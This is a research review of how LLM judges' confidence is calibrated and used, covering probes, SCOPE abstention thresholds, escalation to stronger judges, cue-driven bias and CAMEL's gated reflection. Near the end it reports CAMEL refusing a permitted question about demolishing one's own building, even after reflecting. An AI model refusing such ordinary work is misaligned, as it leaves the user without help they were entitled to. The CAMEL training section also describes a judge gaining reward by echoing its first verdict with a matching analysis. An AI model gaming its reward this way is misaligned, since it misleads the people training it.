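AUROC summarizes the whole ranking in one figure, so it can also understate a probe's advantage. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) had three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters judge their own solutions to mathematics problems, and compared a probe with the yes/no token probability from the same run. They assumed that a person could review only the 5% of answers with the lowest scores. At that limit, the probe caught between 1.3 and 22.5 percentage points more of the errors than the token probability did, with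 a median of 7.4. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the probe caught 9.3 points more, even though the two scores had no clear difference in AUROC. Someone who plans to check a small, fixed share of labels should measure performance at that share.

### Too cautious on easy comparisons

On RewardBench the result reversed, with stated confidence better calibrated than the probe. Stated confidence had an ECE between 0.007 and 0.078 on the six judges, compared with 0.067 to 0.190 for the probe. Radharapu and colleagues explain that these judges get most of RewardBench right, so their habitual overconfidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probe has learned to give lower confidence estimates.

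J1-Llama-8B, the smaller J1 model, had an accuracy of 54% to 72% on the five checkable parts of PPE and 84% on RewardBench. If the judge was overconfident throughout, adding its ECE to its accuracy gives its average stated confidence, which comes to between 76% and 84% on the PPE parts and 85% on RewardBench. Its stated confidence stayed at about 80% almost regardless of how hard the questions were, which was nearly correct on RewardBench. The probe, which was trained on verdicts that were right about 60% of the time, was underconfident on RewardBench. Its ECE of 0.190 there implies an average confidence of around 65%, if its confidence was too low throughout, so it also barely adjusted to the easier questions.

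A different training loss shifts the trade-off but doesn't remove it. With cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident errors more heavily, the probe on Llama 70B improved from 0.120 to 0.065 on RewardBench and worsened from 0.037 to 0.150 on checkable PPE questions. Radharapu and colleagues point out that excess caution is safer than overconfidence in fields such as medicine or law, where a confident wrong verdict does the most harm. But if someone used such a cautious probe to filter training data, a fixed threshold of 80% would discard many good labels.

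Moving a probe to new data can damage the ranking of its scores as well as their level. When Gulati and Wunder trained a probe on one of two mathematics datasets and applied it to the other, its AUROC fell for every model in both directions. They also changed the model's numerical precision and the permitted answer length between the datasets, so the questions may not be the only cause of the drop. A developer probably has to recheck a probe after any such change, and a retrained judge may need a new probe.

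### How overconfident judges are

*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Tian, Han and colleagues, 2025) measured the three sources other than the probe on JudgeBench, using 14 judges. Nearly all the judges were overconfident, some severely. The table gives the ECE for a few of them. The paper reports no token-probability figures for two of the models in the table.

| Judge | Stated confidence | Agreement over ten runs | Token probability |
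|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.393 | 0.471 | 0.451 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.264 | 0.349 | 0.345 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.180 | 0.345 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.121 | 0.072 | 0.068 |
| R1-Distill-Llama | 0.310 | 0.151 | – |

GPT-4o was right about half the time, but its ten runs almost always agreed. Stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement across runs for nine of the 14 judges and worse for the other five, including all three DeepSeek-R1 models.

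Some of these figures probably exaggerate the problem. Mistral-Nemo scored 20% and GPT-4.1-nano 27% on a choice between two responses, where random guessing would score 50%. Scores that low suggest a stricter scoring rule, such as counting a verdict as right only if it holds in both orders of the responses. Confidence in a single verdict will look inflated under such a rule.

The models are also old. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets 96.4% of JudgeBench right, so its average confidence there can exceed its accuracy by at most 3.6 points. It could be more overconfident on harder comparisons, where its accuracy is lower.

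In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?*, Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues (2026) studied a related task, deciding whether a student's answer satisfies one item of a marking scheme. Seven models graded answers in chemistry, general science and electronics. Stated confidence had an average ECE of 0.166, against 0.229 for agreement over five runs and 0.235 for token probability. Measuring agreement took five times as much compute as asking for stated confidence, and its ECE was 38% higher.

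Agreement between runs overstates the graders' accuracy because a grader that misreads an answer tends to misread it the same way each time. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, which counts as 100% confidence. Four agreed in 6.1% and three in 4.5%, so average confidence was about 97%. The graders were right about 74% of the time, and this 23-point gap accounts for nearly all of the calibration error.

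Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) here, but it wasn't good enough to automate much of the grading. If a school accepted at most 5% errors among automatically graded answers, it could automate grading for 19.5% of all answers with the best combination of model, method and dataset.

### Why the studies disagree

In these results, stated confidence does better than repeated agreement more often than not, but the order changes from judge to judge. Part of the reason, as RewardBench already showed, is that a source gets a better ECE when its confidence happens to be close to the judge's accuracy on that dataset. A change in difficulty can therefore reorder the sources even if the judge's behavior stays the same.

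A judge's token probabilities depend heavily on whether it reasons before giving its verdict. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how widely GPT-4o spread its probability over the possible verdicts on RewardBench. On a scale where the two verdicts are 0 and 1, the average standard deviation was 0.065 when the judge answered at once and 0.002 when it reasoned first. This effect led Bai and colleagues to clamp their labels. As *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) points out, a near-certain token is therefore no evidence that the judge favored the same verdict throughout its reasoning.

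Skipping the reasoning keeps the spread in a judge's token probabilities but can reduce accuracy. Using those probabilities, GPT-4o scored 90.5% on RewardBench without reasoning and 88.6% with it. But Prometheus-2-7B, a small model built for judging, fell from 69.7% with reasoning to 48.8% without it.

Tian and colleagues' prompt asked for the verdict first and the explanation afterwards. If a model doesn't reason privately before answering, ten runs are effectively ten draws from one token's probabilities, so the rate of agreement among them should be close to the token probability. As expected, the two methods' ECE values differ by less than half a point for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini. The R1 models reason before they answer, so each run can take a different path, and disagreement among the ten can reflect real doubt. This probably explains why repetition worked better for them, though nobody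 has tested it by changing only the prompt.

More reasoning doesn't reliably improve the calibration of a judge's stated confidence. In the grading study, the reasoning version of Qwen3-80B was better calibrated than the ordinary version on long chemistry answers (0.142 against 0.197) but worse on both sets of short answers. GPT-OSS-120B's calibration hardly changed between its low, medium and high reasoning settings.

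The text before a fixed answer can change whether the answer's token probability or the model's stated confidence is better calibrated. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models on four question-answering datasets. They kept each answer and its stated confidence fixed and measured the answer's token probability after different preceding text. The average token score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ECE gap between the two confidence measures shifted by 0.287 on average, about as much as the original gap of 0.304, and in 8 of 20 settings their order reversed. The study used ordinary questions rather than judging tasks, but the probability of a judge's verdict token depends on the preceding text in the same way.

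One direct comparison on pairwise judging favours asking the judge for its confidence over reading token probabilities. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tested both on 490 pairs, asking the judge to state the probability that response A was better. Across bins of similar confidence, the average calibration error was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. When token probabilities gave A about a 3% chance, A won 31% of the time. The average errors weight every bin equally, however few pairs it holds, so they aren't comparable with the ECE values above.

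When a judge is available only through a commercial interface, the sensible default is to ask it for a probability and use a few hundred labelled verdicts to find out how far to discount that probability. A probe makes sense for someone who runs an open model at scale and can keep the probe's training labels up to date.

### Preferences that the verdict loses

The probes described so far estimate whether a verdict is right. A probe can also learn to predict which response people prefer, so its prediction can replace the judge's verdict. In *Opening LLM Judges*, Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) trained such probes for 50 open judges. Their hardest test was the adversarial part of LLMBar, a benchmark in which the response that looks better on the surface follows the instruction less well.

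The judges' verdicts, averaged over both orders, matched the human labels only 45.6% of the time. Probes on the same judges' activations reached 84.6%. When a judge picks the wrong response, its activations may therefore still contain the information needed to pick the right one.

The probe may be picking up on response length. In this benchmark the worse response is usually the longer one, and a rule that always prefers the shorter response gets 79.9% accuracy without a judge. Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length, position and seven other surface features before fitting the probe, and accuracy dropped to 68.6%. With shuffled labels it was 50.7%. A large part of the headline gain therefore came from surface features, but accuracy was still about 18 points above chance without them.

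Over eight benchmarks, a simpler version of the probe beat the raw verdict by an average of 11.7 percentage points. Running each comparison in both orders and averaging, which needs no labels, recovered nearly five of those points. The rest of the gain was concentrated where length predicts the human label. On JudgeBench and on HH-RLHF, a set of human preferences about assistant replies, the probe did no better than averaging the two orders. It also gave no advantage when judges scored one response at a time against a rubric. Mukherjee and Sitaram suggest checking how well length alone predicts the labels before building a probe. Across the eight benchmarks, that measure had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the probe's gain.

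A judge's confidence is also unreliable on tasks where its verdicts are poor. On adversarial LLMBar, the margin between the judge's verdict options scored 0.431 at identifying its errors, which is worse than chance, so a filter that kept the most confident verdicts would have kept more of the wrong ones. The probe's confidence scored 0.39 higher than the margin.

The preferences recovered by the probe also made better training labels than the judge's verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on preference labels from three sources and measured how often it favoured the response people had preferred. On LLMBar it scored 46.3% after training on verdicts, 78.7% on probe labels and 82.5% on human labels, though the test had only 80 items. On RewardBench 2, where the verdicts were mostly sound, the same judge's probe labels raised the score from 90.6% to 93.1%.

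The experiments show that a probe can extract the preference and, separately, that editing activations in the middle layers can change the verdict. As Mukherjee and Sitaram say, it is still an open question whether the judge uses the extracted information when it decides. The results therefore don't mean that the judge "knew" the right answer and suppressed it.

### Sure, consistent and wrong

Suppose a judge has learned, wrongly, that eleven minutes of boiling leaves a runny yolk. It will pick the eleven-minute recipe in all ten runs, give the verdict token a probability near 1 and state high confidence. Its output shows no sign of the error, as with Li's judge that is right only 30% of the time.

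Adding other judges helps only partly, because separate models often make the same mistakes. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, suggest that shared training data and stylistic habits are among the causes. Their risk score combines a panel's uncertainty with signs of instability, such as a verdict that changes when the responses swap places. It outperformed the four other methods they tried, but among the half of LLMBar items with the lowest risk scores, the majority verdict of a five-judge panel was still wrong 23.8% of the time.

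A probe can partly avoid this problem because its training labels come from outside the judge. If enough of those labels mark the judge's verdicts on cooking times as wrong, the probe can learn to assign lower confidence to verdicts of that kind, even when the judge is confident. But Gulati and Wunder point out that the judge's belief matches the truth in most training examples, so a probe that has learned only to read that belief will score almost as well as one that detects errors. Their outputs differ only on comparisons where the judge is sincerely mistaken. There, the belief-reading probe would assign high confidence to the wrong verdict, as in the case of the eleven-minute egg.

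## SCOPE: withholding uncertain verdicts

A confidence score that misses some errors is still useful if a developer knows how many errors remain above a given cut-off. *SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a way to set that cut-off. The developer chooses an acceptable error rate, such as 10%, and a program withholds the most uncertain verdicts so that the error rate among the rest stays within that limit. Researchers call this abstention.

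### From two orders to one score

The judge answers with a single letter and writes no analysis. As in Google's labelling experiments, the program takes the probability of the same response in both orders, p₁ and p₂, and averages the two:

p = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

The response with the higher average wins. The uncertainty of the verdict is the entropy of the average:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

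Entropy is 1 bit when p is one half and 0 when p is 0 or 1. Suppose the judge gives the six-minute egg recipe a probability of 0.9 when it comes first and 0.4 when it comes second. The average is 0.65, which has an entropy of 0.93 bits, close to the maximum. If the recipe gets 0.9 in both positions, the entropy is 0.47 bits. A single run with the recipe listed first would give 0.9 in both cases.

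The entropy formula adds no information to the averaged probability. Entropy falls steadily as the average moves away from one half, so a cut-off of 0.93 bits is the same as a cut-off of 65% confidence. Averaging the two orders is the useful step, because the averaged score separated right verdicts from wrong ones better than the probability from one order did. This held in all twelve combinations of judge and benchmark in the main experiment, although the gain in AUROC ranged from 0.001 to 0.073. The score does not distinguish hesitation from position bias, because a probability of 0.65 in both orders gives the same entropy as 0.9 in one order and 0.4 in the other.

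### How the threshold is set

The program needs a set of labelled comparisons to fit the threshold. For each possible threshold, it counts the verdicts it would keep, k, and the wrong ones among them, w. With a target error rate α, a threshold passes if

(w + 1) / k ≤ α

The program chooses the loosest threshold that passes, and withholds every verdict if none passes. The extra 1 allows for the chance that the next, unlabelled verdict is wrong. At a target of 10%, a threshold that keeps 100 verdicts can pass with at most nine errors, and one that keeps fewer than ten can't pass. At 5%, even a threshold with no errors must keep at least twenty verdicts to pass.

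Badshah and colleagues state that this rule guarantees an error rate of at most α among kept verdicts, averaged over possible calibration sets. The guarantee assumes that the labelled and new comparisons are exchangeable, meaning that if a new comparison were shuffled in with the labelled ones, it could only be picked out by chance. Harder questions, a different prompt or responses from a different model would break this assumption. Training a model on the labels also breaks it, because the model's responses change as it learns.

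The proof has a gap even when the assumption holds. It treats the new comparison as having the same expected error as the labelled ones, but the program chose the threshold because the labelled ones had few errors there. Suppose a judge flips a coin and reports random confidence. In about one calibration set in a thousand, its ten most confident verdicts are all right by chance, which is enough to pass at a target of 10%. In nearly all the others, the program keeps nothing. Every new verdict it keeps therefore follows a lucky calibration set, and half of those new verdicts are wrong.

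The gap should matter much less when the judge's confidence is informative and the calibration set is large, as in most of the experiments.

### How much survives

Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges on 2,000 comparisons each from MT-Bench, RewardBench and Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between two anonymous chatbots. They left out ties, used half the comparisons to fit the threshold and half to test it, and repeated this with 1,000 random splits. At a target of 10%, the average error rate among kept verdicts was between 9.7% and 9.9% everywhere. The share kept varied widely:

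| Judge | MT-Bench | RewardBench | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.6% | 59.4% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.4% | 89.2% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 50.2% | 98.3% | 55.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 54.3% | 93.5% | 58.3% |

The figures on RewardBench are high partly because the task is easy. Qwen2.5-32B was wrong on only 10.6% of the comparisons to begin with, so the program had little to withhold. On JudgeBench, where correctness often depends on reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B kept 2.3% of its verdicts and Qwen2.5-14B kept 11.4%.

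Judges withhold more verdicts when the error target is stricter. The next table gives the share of MT-Bench verdicts that the smallest and largest judges kept at each target. The average error rate stayed below the target at every level.

| Target error rate | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| 10% | 24.6% | 54.3% |
| 15% | 55.6% | 79.0% |
| 20% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| 25% | 99.1% | 100% |

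These are averages over many splits, but a developer fits the threshold only once. For Skywork-Critic, a small model built for judging, the error rate on MT-Bench averaged 9.8% with a standard deviation of 2.3 percentage points. Many splits must have exceeded 10%, though part of the variation comes from the limited size of the test set.

Badshah and colleagues also compared SCOPE with a simple threshold that doesn't allow for an extra error. On MT-Bench with Qwen2.5-7B, the simple threshold kept 10.2% of verdicts and SCOPE kept 24.6%. Allowing for an extra error makes a threshold stricter, so SCOPE probably kept more because it averaged probabilities from both orders, while the simple threshold used only one.

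A threshold set on one benchmark can be too loose or too strict for another when their comparisons aren't exchangeable. Thresholds from RewardBench produced error rates of 15.7% to 19.3% on MT-Bench and 14.9% to 20.3% on Chatbot Arena, up to twice the target. Thresholds from MT-Bench were too strict for RewardBench. Errors there fell to between 3.5% and 5.3%, but Llama-3.1-70B kept only 61.8% of its verdicts instead of 93.3%.

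Wrong calibration labels also make the threshold too strict, at least when the mistakes are random. When Badshah and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels, the share of verdicts that Llama-3.1-70B kept on MT-Bench fell from 54.8% to 14.7%, and with 10% reversed it fell to 2.2%. Even a flawless judge appears to be wrong 10% of the time when one label in ten is wrong. Disagreement between readers, as over the two autumn poems, has a similar effect when each label is a single vote. Mistakes that the judge and the labellers share, such as favouring long answers, would instead loosen the threshold, because the judge's errors would count as correct.

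With about 200 labels, SCOPE kept nearly as many verdicts as with 1,000. It also requires access to the judge's token probabilities.

### Passing doubtful cases to a stronger judge

A developer who needs a label for every comparison can escalate the uncertain ones to another model, instead of withholding them or having the same judge re-evaluate them. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* using JEV, a commercial decision model, meaning one that returns a probability for each permitted answer and generates no text. JEV cost $0.044 per 1,000 judgements, compared with $12.18 for GPT-6 Astra at low reasoning effort.

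JEV judges each pair in both orders and the program averages the probabilities, as in SCOPE. If JEV's confidence reaches the threshold, its verdict is final. Otherwise GPT-6 judges the pair without seeing JEV's answer. Li and colleagues fixed a threshold of 0.9 before testing the first two sets in the table. For the other two sets they ran a live test with thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99, each fitted on 100 labelled pairs.

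| Test set | JEV alone | Both together | GPT-6 alone | Escalated | Cost relative to GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8% | 93.7% | 92.4% | 25% | 27% |
| JudgeBench, GPT-4o responses | 81.3% | 92.2% | 93.0% | 65% | 67% |
| PPE, checkable answers | 78.2% | 88.2% | 88.2% | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude responses | 70.9% | 94.7% | 94.7% | 89% | 91% |

On the GPT-4o responses from JudgeBench, the combination kept 99% of GPT-6's accuracy but saved only a third of the cost. The saving shrinks as the cheap judge gets weaker. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), a survey of decision models, describes a case where the first judge performed close to chance and the system had to escalate at least 92% of items.

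Escalation is a form of revision, so it raises accuracy only when it corrects more verdicts than it corrupts. In single runs on 350 JudgeBench pairs, GPT-6 was right on 60 of JEV's 75 errors and wrong on nine of the 275 pairs that JEV got right. The correction rate was therefore 80% and the corruption rate 3.3%, far below the 22% at which new errors would cancel the corrections. On RewardBench, replacing every JEV verdict with GPT-6's would have fixed 54 errors and introduced 60. Escalating only the doubtful quarter of JEV's verdicts did better than either judge alone, though some of that lead may come from faulty labels. In a blind review of 29 RewardBench pairs on which the two judges disagreed, a person sided with GPT-6 on 17 and with JEV on five.

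JEV does well when the answer is visible in the text, but falls behind GPT-6 when it has to work something out. The gap was 7 percentage points on expert knowledge, 13 on code, 14 on mathematics and 28 on logic puzzles. JEV's confidence was often low on such items, and when it was, the program escalated them.

Misleading style is more troublesome because it produces confident errors. On RM-Bench pairs where the wrong answer was written more elaborately, JEV was 13.5 points less accurate than GPT-6. On these pairs, 7.9% of the verdicts JEV gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was the more elaborate one. On general answers with no reference to check against, JEV and two GPT models each matched 53% to 56% of the human labels while reporting average confidence above 90%. JEV's confidence there identified its errors no better than chance, so no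 confidence threshold would have helped.

A stronger judge can't correct errors that it shares with a weaker one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 84 of JEV's most confident mistakes in grading against a rubric. Three language models gave the same answer as JEV in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. A stricter threshold would have escalated more of those items without correcting many. Some of these "mistakes" may again be wrong labels. When Li and colleagues reviewed 26 factual items that both JEV and GPT-6 had supposedly missed, the evidence did not support the label in 24.

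Their results also show that a threshold can fail on a mixture of easy and hard tasks. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, they chose a threshold of 0.7 using 96 pairs, two thirds of them from RewardBench. This threshold gained 0.8 points on RewardBench but lost 4.8 on JudgeBench. In simulations, when a rule accepted an estimated loss of up to two points, the actual loss exceeded two points in 40–50% of attempts. Requiring the pessimistic end of the estimate to stay within two points cut this to about 5% with roughly 100 labels. Fitting a separate threshold for each benchmark cut it to 0.6%.

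### Bias that survives calibration

A threshold limits the average error rate, but errors can still be much more common for one kind of response. Suppose a program keeps 1,000 verdicts and 100 are wrong, which exactly meets a 10% target. In 50 of the comparisons, the better response has a frustrated tone, and the judge gets 30 of those wrong. The error rate is 60% in that group and 7.4% elsewhere, a difference that can't be seen from the overall rate.

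In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) looked for such weaknesses in eight decision models, including JEV, and seven language models. They took pairs with a known better response and added a cue that shouldn't matter, such as an invented citation or a claim that most people prefer one answer. They counted the verdicts that changed and subtracted the number that changed when they repeated the original prompt. They classed a model as biased if the cue reliably changed more than five verdicts in 100.

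Every decision model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and better calibration wasn't associated with less bias. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between calibration measures and average bias ranged from −0.36 to 0.40, depending on the measure and the data. Eight models are too few to rule out a weak link, but JEV shows that a well-calibrated model can still be biased. On questions with definite answers, its expected calibration error was 0.03 and its accuracy was nearly 100%. When the better response was rewritten to be emotional, its accuracy was 27%. For the median decision model, the same change reduced accuracy from 99% to 42%.

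This drop may overstate the bias. Both responses in those pairs reached the correct answer, and the better one was better only in clarity and coherence. GPT-4-Turbo wrote the emotional versions and may have made them less clear, in which case the judge would sometimes be right to change its verdict. Lukassen and colleagues did not have people check the new pairs.

In most of the tests, withholding or escalating low-confidence verdicts would still catch most of the reversals, since the cue reversed 30% of verdicts given with less than 60% confidence but only 3% of those given with more than 90%. The exceptions were an emotional tone or a citation on the better response, which reversed confident verdicts too. Asking the judge in both orders doesn't help with either, since averaging removes only position bias.

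Whether escalation helps depends on the cue. The five language models from 2026 hardly reacted to position, so they could correct a decision model's position bias. But they were as sensitive to emotional tone as the decision models were, and their median accuracy fell from 97% to 30% in that test. When a decision model changed its verdict there, a 2026 language model also changed its verdict about three-quarters of the time.

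A cue can also distort a label without reversing the verdict. In the tests of citations, position, claimed majorities and tone, the median decision model kept its verdict but moved its probability by more than 0.10 on 19–24% of prompts. These shifts don't affect hard labels, but they do change soft labels like Anthropic's, and so affect the reward model trained on them.

### What withholding does to a training set

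Neither Badshah and colleagues nor Li and colleagues trained a model on the labels they kept, so the effect on training has to be inferred. The most obvious change is in the mix of tasks. At a 10% target, Qwen2.5-14B kept 89.2% of its verdicts on RewardBench and 11.4% on JudgeBench. A developer who started with 1,000 comparisons like RewardBench's and 1,000 like JudgeBench's would keep 892 and 114 of them, respectively. The difficult reasoning comparisons, like those in JudgeBench, would shrink from half of the data to about a ninth, even though a reward model probably has the most to learn from them.

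Selection can also teach a false rule even when every surviving label is right. JEV was at least 90% confident on 48% of the RM-Bench pairs in which the wrong answer was more elaborate. Suppose it is that confident on 80% of the pairs in which the right answer is more elaborate. From 100 pairs of each kind, the program would keep 48 of the first and 80 of the second. Even if someone then corrected all the remaining errors, the elaborate answer would win in 62.5% of the training data, up from 50% in the original pairs. A reward model trained on this data could learn to favour elaborate writing.

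Withholding uncertain verdicts also removes near-ties. A soft label of 0.6 keeps the gap between two scores small, but a withheld pair doesn't affect it. The reward model may then give very different scores to two poems that readers like about equally, because it learned only from pairs with a clear winner. In evaluation, the win rate covers only comparisons where the judge was confident, which makes it a poor basis for ranking two models of similar quality.

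Escalating difficult pairs to a stronger judge avoids most of this by keeping them in the data, but it also introduces that judge's biases. A developer who prefers to withhold the pairs can compare the kept and withheld ones by task, length and style, and have people label a random sample of those withheld. Adding the labeled sample back, weighted to represent all the withheld pairs, would restore the original mix.

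## CAMEL: a second look when the first verdict is uncertain

When a verdict is doubtful and no stronger judge is available, a developer can have the same judge examine the comparison further. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a reward model that does this, starting from Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. The reward model gives a single-token verdict on every comparison, and writes an analysis and a second verdict only when the first one looks uncertain.

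### A margin of five

The prompt asks the judge for an initial verdict, then a reconsideration of both responses, then a final verdict. As soon as the judge has given the initial verdict, a program calculates the confidence margin, the absolute difference between the log-probabilities of the two verdict tokens:

c = |log P(A) − log P(B)|

If the margin is 5 or more, the program stops and keeps the first verdict. If it is smaller, the judge writes its reflection, and the second verdict replaces the first.

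A margin of 5 means that one token is e⁵, or about 148, times as probable as the other. Counting only those two tokens, the favoured verdict has a probability of 148/149, or 99.3%. Suppose the judge gives the six-minute egg recipe a probability of 0.93 and the eleven-minute one 0.05. The ratio is 18.6 and the margin is 2.9, which is below 5, so the judge has to look again even though it strongly favours the right recipe.

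Such a strict threshold makes sense because the judge is overconfident. The table splits the first verdicts at a margin of 5.

| Benchmark | Share at or above 5 | Errors among these | Errors among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 67.3% | 3.0% | 19.0% |
| RM-Bench | 58.7% | 12.5% | 37.3% |
| JudgeBench | 33.9% | 22.9% | 42.9% |

If the probabilities were calibrated, fewer than one in 149 of the confident verdicts would be wrong, but on JudgeBench nearly one in four is. The margin is still useful for sorting verdicts, since errors are much more common below the threshold on all three benchmarks. Zhu and colleagues found the same broad trend in six other open models. Training shifted CAMEL's margins downwards, so a developer has to choose the threshold after training. Zhu and colleagues suggest using a small labelled set to choose it.

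The margin can miss some kinds of doubt. CAMEL calculates it from one order of the responses, so a strong preference for one position looks like confidence; SCOPE averages both orders. The margin also ignores any probability that falls on tokens other than the verdicts. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) found that three Qwen3 judges opened with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. Forcing a choice on such pairs mostly returned whichever response came first. Across all the judges in the paper, 89.7% of these forced verdicts flipped when the responses were swapped, compared with 47.5% of the verdicts the judges reached after writing. CAMEL is trained to open with a verdict, so this problem probably affects it less.

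*Reason Only When Needed* (2026) proposes a gate that doesn't depend on one token's probability. The model generates several answers in parallel and reasons at length only if their agreement falls below 0.8. About 58% of the benchmark samples passed the gate with short reasoning. The drawback is that the model must generate several answers for every input.

### Why uncertain verdicts repay the effort

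A second look gains more where the first verdicts are less accurate, according to the revision formula in the first section. Suppose reflection corrects 40% of wrong verdicts and overturns 4% of right ones, regardless of the pair. The confident RewardBench verdicts are 97% accurate, so reflection would correct 1.2 verdicts in every 100 and overturn 3.9, lowering accuracy by 2.7 points. The uncertain RewardBench verdicts are 81% accurate, so reflection would raise accuracy by 4.4 points. The uncertain RM-Bench verdicts are only 62.7% accurate, and the gain would be 12.4 points.

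In practice the rates also change with confidence. When a judge is sure of its verdict, it may be less likely to repair an error but also less likely to abandon a right answer. The first effect weakens the case for a second look and the second strengthens it, so the only way to tell whether confident verdicts deserve one is to count how many are repaired and how many are spoiled.

### Training with forced first verdicts

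Zhu and colleagues first trained the model to name the preferred response in public preference data covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several reflections on each pair of responses, each ending in a final verdict. The reward is +1 for a correct final verdict and −1 for a wrong one, and training makes reflections with above-average rewards more likely. The first verdict gets no direct reward because training treats it as part of the prompt.

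With this reward alone, a model whose first verdict is usually right can get most of the reward by repeating that verdict and writing an analysis to match. To prevent this, Zhu and colleagues put every pair into the training data twice, once with a forced first verdict of A and once with B. They call this counterfactual prefix augmentation.

Suppose A is the better response. A model that always repeats the first verdict earns +1 on the copy where that verdict is A and −1 on the copy where it is B, for an average of zero. A model that always reverses the first verdict also averages zero. To earn more, the model has to keep A in one copy and switch from B to A in the other, which requires comparing the responses.

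The forced verdicts used in training are right exactly half the time, so they carry no information about which response is better, and the judge's best strategy is to ignore them. In use, the first verdict is the judge's own and is right about three times in four on RM-Bench, so it is evidence. A good reviser would give it some weight, but this training rewards the judge for ignoring the first verdict.

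### Accuracy with and without reflection

Zhu and colleagues compared three ways of running the trained model.

| Version | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First verdict only | 90.5% | 74.8% | 65.2% | 76.8% |
| Reflection below a margin of 5 | 92.4% | 81.9% | 69.1% | 81.1% |
| Reflection always | 92.8% | 84.2% | 71.6% | 82.9% |

Always reflecting adds 6.1 points on average, while gated reflection adds 4.3. The gain is smallest on RewardBench, where the first verdict is already right nine times in ten. Always reflecting corrected 77 more verdicts than it made wrong on RewardBench's 2,985 pairs, and 1,233 more on RM-Bench's roughly 12,000 comparisons.

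Using the margin to choose which pairs get reflection is worthwhile only if it beats choosing them at random. Reflecting on a random third of the pairs should capture about a third of the gain from reflecting on all of them. On RewardBench, the 33% of pairs chosen by margin captured 83% of the gain. On RM-Bench, 41% of pairs captured 76% of the gain. But on JudgeBench, 66% of pairs captured 61% of the gain, so a random choice would have done about as well.

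Zhu and colleagues also tried other thresholds. The next table gives accuracy and, in brackets, the average number of tokens the judge wrote per pair. Its accuracies differ from those above by two or three points, probably because the main results average over subject areas while these count every pair equally.

| Benchmark | Threshold 3 | Threshold 5 | Threshold 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 93.5% (105) | 94.2% (298) | 94.3% (560) |
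| RM-Bench | 81.3% (219) | 84.9% (505) | 87.2% (784) |
| JudgeBench | 65.6% (610) | 67.1% (1,114) | 66.0% (1,459) |

Raising the threshold from 5 to 7 nearly doubles the amount of text on RewardBench but adds only a tenth of a point. The same change adds 2.3 points on RM-Bench. The drop on JudgeBench is about seven pairs, too few to mean much.

These figures also give a rough estimate of how many reflections the judge needs to gain one right verdict, if they come from the same run as the net corrections. On RM-Bench, it needs about five on uncertain pairs and 22 on confident pairs. On RewardBench, it needs about 13 on uncertain pairs and several hundred on confident ones.

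Reflection would therefore still improve confident verdicts on RM-Bench. When Zhu and colleagues forced the judge to reflect on them, it corrected 385 of 877 errors, or 44%. The net gain implies that only about 65 of some 6,100 correct verdicts (1%) became wrong, far below the 6.3% at which the new errors would cancel the corrections. The gate saves computation on this benchmark but loses some accuracy. On RewardBench, forced reflection corrected only 10 of 61 confident errors.

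One error that remained after reflection involves a user who asks how best to destroy an old building on their own property. Response A refuses and suggests renovation. Response B, labeled better in the benchmark, explains permits, asbestos checks and hiring a demolition company. CAMEL chose the refusal with a margin of 5.6. When forced to reflect, it acknowledged that B seemed helpful but raised a concern about the word "destroy", and chose the refusal again. Unlike in tests that press a judge to reconsider, nobody had disputed the first verdict.

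### What the ablation shows

To find out where the improvement comes from, Zhu and colleagues ran versions of the model without parts of the training. The versions on the right side of the table reflect on every pair.

| Training | First verdict only | Reflection always | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 73.8% | +1.9 |
| Supervised | 76.0% | 76.4% | +0.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on a single verdict | 79.2% | 82.7% | +3.5 |
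| CAMEL | 76.8% | 82.9% | +6.1 |

Reflection helps little without reinforcement learning, perhaps because supervised training rewarded the model only for naming the winner, not for its written analysis. CAMEL gains the most from reflection partly because its first verdict is weaker. The version trained to get a single verdict right starts 2.4 points higher, and its final score is almost the same as CAMEL's.

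This table gives little support for Zhu and colleagues' claim that the forced verdicts are "crucial". When both models always reflect, CAMEL leads the version trained without forced verdicts by less than 0.2 points on average. CAMEL is 2.8 points better on RewardBench, 0.2 better on RM-Bench and 2.6 worse on JudgeBench. The CAMEL row in their ablation table is the gated version, at 81.1%. The version trained without forced verdicts beats that by 1.6 points, although Zhu and colleagues write that it "still underperforms CAMEL".

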